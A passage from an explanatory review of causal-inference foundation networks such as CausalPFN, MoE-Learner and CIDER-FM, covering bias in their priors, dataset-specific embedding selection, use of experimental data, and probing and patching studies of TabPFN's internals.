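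Stith and colleagues also review other studies that found problems with the priors. Valentyn Melnychuk and colleagues found that some networks' estimates of the average effect keep a bias from pretraining, possibly because the simulated models contain too little confounding. They propose a correction. Francisco Mourao and colleagues found signs that CausalPFN's uncertainty intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, though the researchers may have skipped a recommended calibration step. Apparently nobody has compared priors for causal networks, as researchers have for predictive ones.

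### Choosing a method to suit the dataset

Ma and Wolfinger adapt the estimate to the dataset without retraining a foundation model. Their MoE-Learner uses four embeddings of every unit, three of which come from TabPFN. The first comes from predicting the outcome from the unit's characteristics and treatment, the second from predicting the treatment, and the third from predicting the outcome from the characteristics alone. The fourth is the characteristics themselves, put on a common scale. To estimate the effect for one unit, the method finds the most similar treated and untreated units in an embedding, takes a weighted average of the outcomes in each group, and subtracts the untreated average from the treated one.

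Only the choice of embedding, which defines "similar", changes with the dataset. The method picks the embedding in which the distance between people has the highest rank correlation with the difference in their outcomes, choosing separately for the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that in one embedding, three people lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and their outcomes differ from that person's by 1, 2 and 6, so the rank correlation is 1. If the people at those distances in another embedding had differences of 6, 1 and 2, the correlation would be −0.5, and the method would choose the first embedding.

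On four benchmark datasets, MoE-Learner had the best average rank among 18 methods for estimating the ATE and among the 17 of those that also estimate CATEs. It had the lowest CATE error on only one dataset and the lowest ATE error on none, but it never did very badly. Compared with CausalPFN, it did better on two datasets and worse on two, by both measures.

The selection rule can't detect hidden confounding. Models A and B produce the same table, so anything calculated from it is the same for both, and Ma and Wolfinger accept that they still need the usual assumptions. Their rule may also favour some embeddings unfairly. Two of the four embeddings come from runs in which TabPFN's input included people's outcomes, which could by itself place people with similar outcomes close together. For treated people, the method chose only between those two.

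### Adding data from other experiments

An experiment can distinguish models A and B even if the editor can't randomise pictures. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide which stories get a photographer, and sending one raises the share of articles with pictures from 30% to 70%. In model A, the share of hits should rise by 0.4 × 60 = 24 percentage points. In model B, it shouldn't change, as long as photographers affect hits only through pictures.

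*CIDER-FM* (Gao, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to use such data. The network takes one table of observational data and others from experiments on different variables, with a label on each value that an experimenter set. It predicts the outcome of an intervention that need not appear in any of the tables. In theory, with unlimited data, an extra experiment either shrinks the set of effects compatible with the evidence or leaves it unchanged. For example, randomising the page's background colour would leave the set unchanged if the colour influenced neither pictures nor hits.

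In simulated linear systems, a version of the network trained only on observational data had a mean squared error of 472. Replacing some of those data with experimental data, while keeping the total number of rows the same, reduced the error to 95. However, the observational-only version was a weak baseline. Its median R² was −0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always guessing the average, while TabPFN, which makes no causal adjustment, reached 0.90 and CIDER-FM reached 0.95. In more complicated nonlinear systems, adding experimental data reduced the error only from 299 to 289, a difference much smaller than the standard errors of about 95.

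Another test used a real device, a tunnel with coloured lights and sensors, to estimate how the red light's setting affects a sensor's reading. In a simulator, the best design combined observational data with experiments on the green light. On the real measurements, this design gave an error of 6,810, compared with 6,861 from observational data alone, which is no clear improvement. All the tests used systems of at most ten variables and assumed that every experiment came from the same population.

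### What researchers know about the inside of these networks

The CausalPFN paper argues that a network trained this way implicitly infers the causal graph before it estimates an effect. Testing this claim would require the methods from the first half of this report, which no study appears to have applied to Do-PFN, CausalPFN or CausalFM. The evidence so far comes from TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict outcomes on data from simulated causal models.

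*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tests whether the causal graph can be recovered from TabPFN's activations. The study froze the network and trained a decoder to predict which variables directly influence which others. On 500 simulated datasets, the decoder did better than several classical algorithms for finding causal graphs, and it worked best on activations from layers 4 to 6 of the network's 12. Replacing TabPFN's weights with random ones made the decoder perform worse, so pretraining contributed to its performance.

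But the decoder had 3.6 million trainable weights, and its design mattered about as much as the choice of TabPFN's weights. Half of the rows in each test dataset came from labelled interventions, so the decoder didn't have to find the graph from observational data alone. The simulations contained no hidden confounders, so the result can't show whether TabPFN represents hidden confounding. As with any probe, the result also doesn't show that TabPFN uses the graph when it makes predictions.

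Two studies intervened on the network instead. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched and removed attention heads in a later version, TabPFN-2.5, and found that removing one head had a much larger effect than removing any other on both simulated datasets. A head's importance for prediction doesn't show that it represents causes. Steering directions computed from some samples failed on new ones.

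Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, biased a frozen TabPFN's attention towards variables that a causal graph marked as relevant. When the test data came from a different distribution, this raised the AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.011. A random graph gave no gain, and the gain grew as the researchers supplied more of the true graph. TabPFN can therefore make some use of causal information supplied to it. The gain also suggests that TabPFN had not already inferred the graph and used it fully, but a gain this small is weak evidence either way.

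A more direct test could use the original 200 articles, where the raw difference is 5.6 shares and the difference after adjusting for topic is 2. A researcher could run CausalPFN on the real table, then again with the topics shuffled among the articles, which should raise its estimate towards 5.6. If patching a few activations from the first run into the second brought the estimate back towards 2, those activations would be good candidates for where the network adjusts for a confounder. The researcher should then repeat the test with a column that influences shares but not pictures, to check that the same activations don't respond to every column that helps predict shares.
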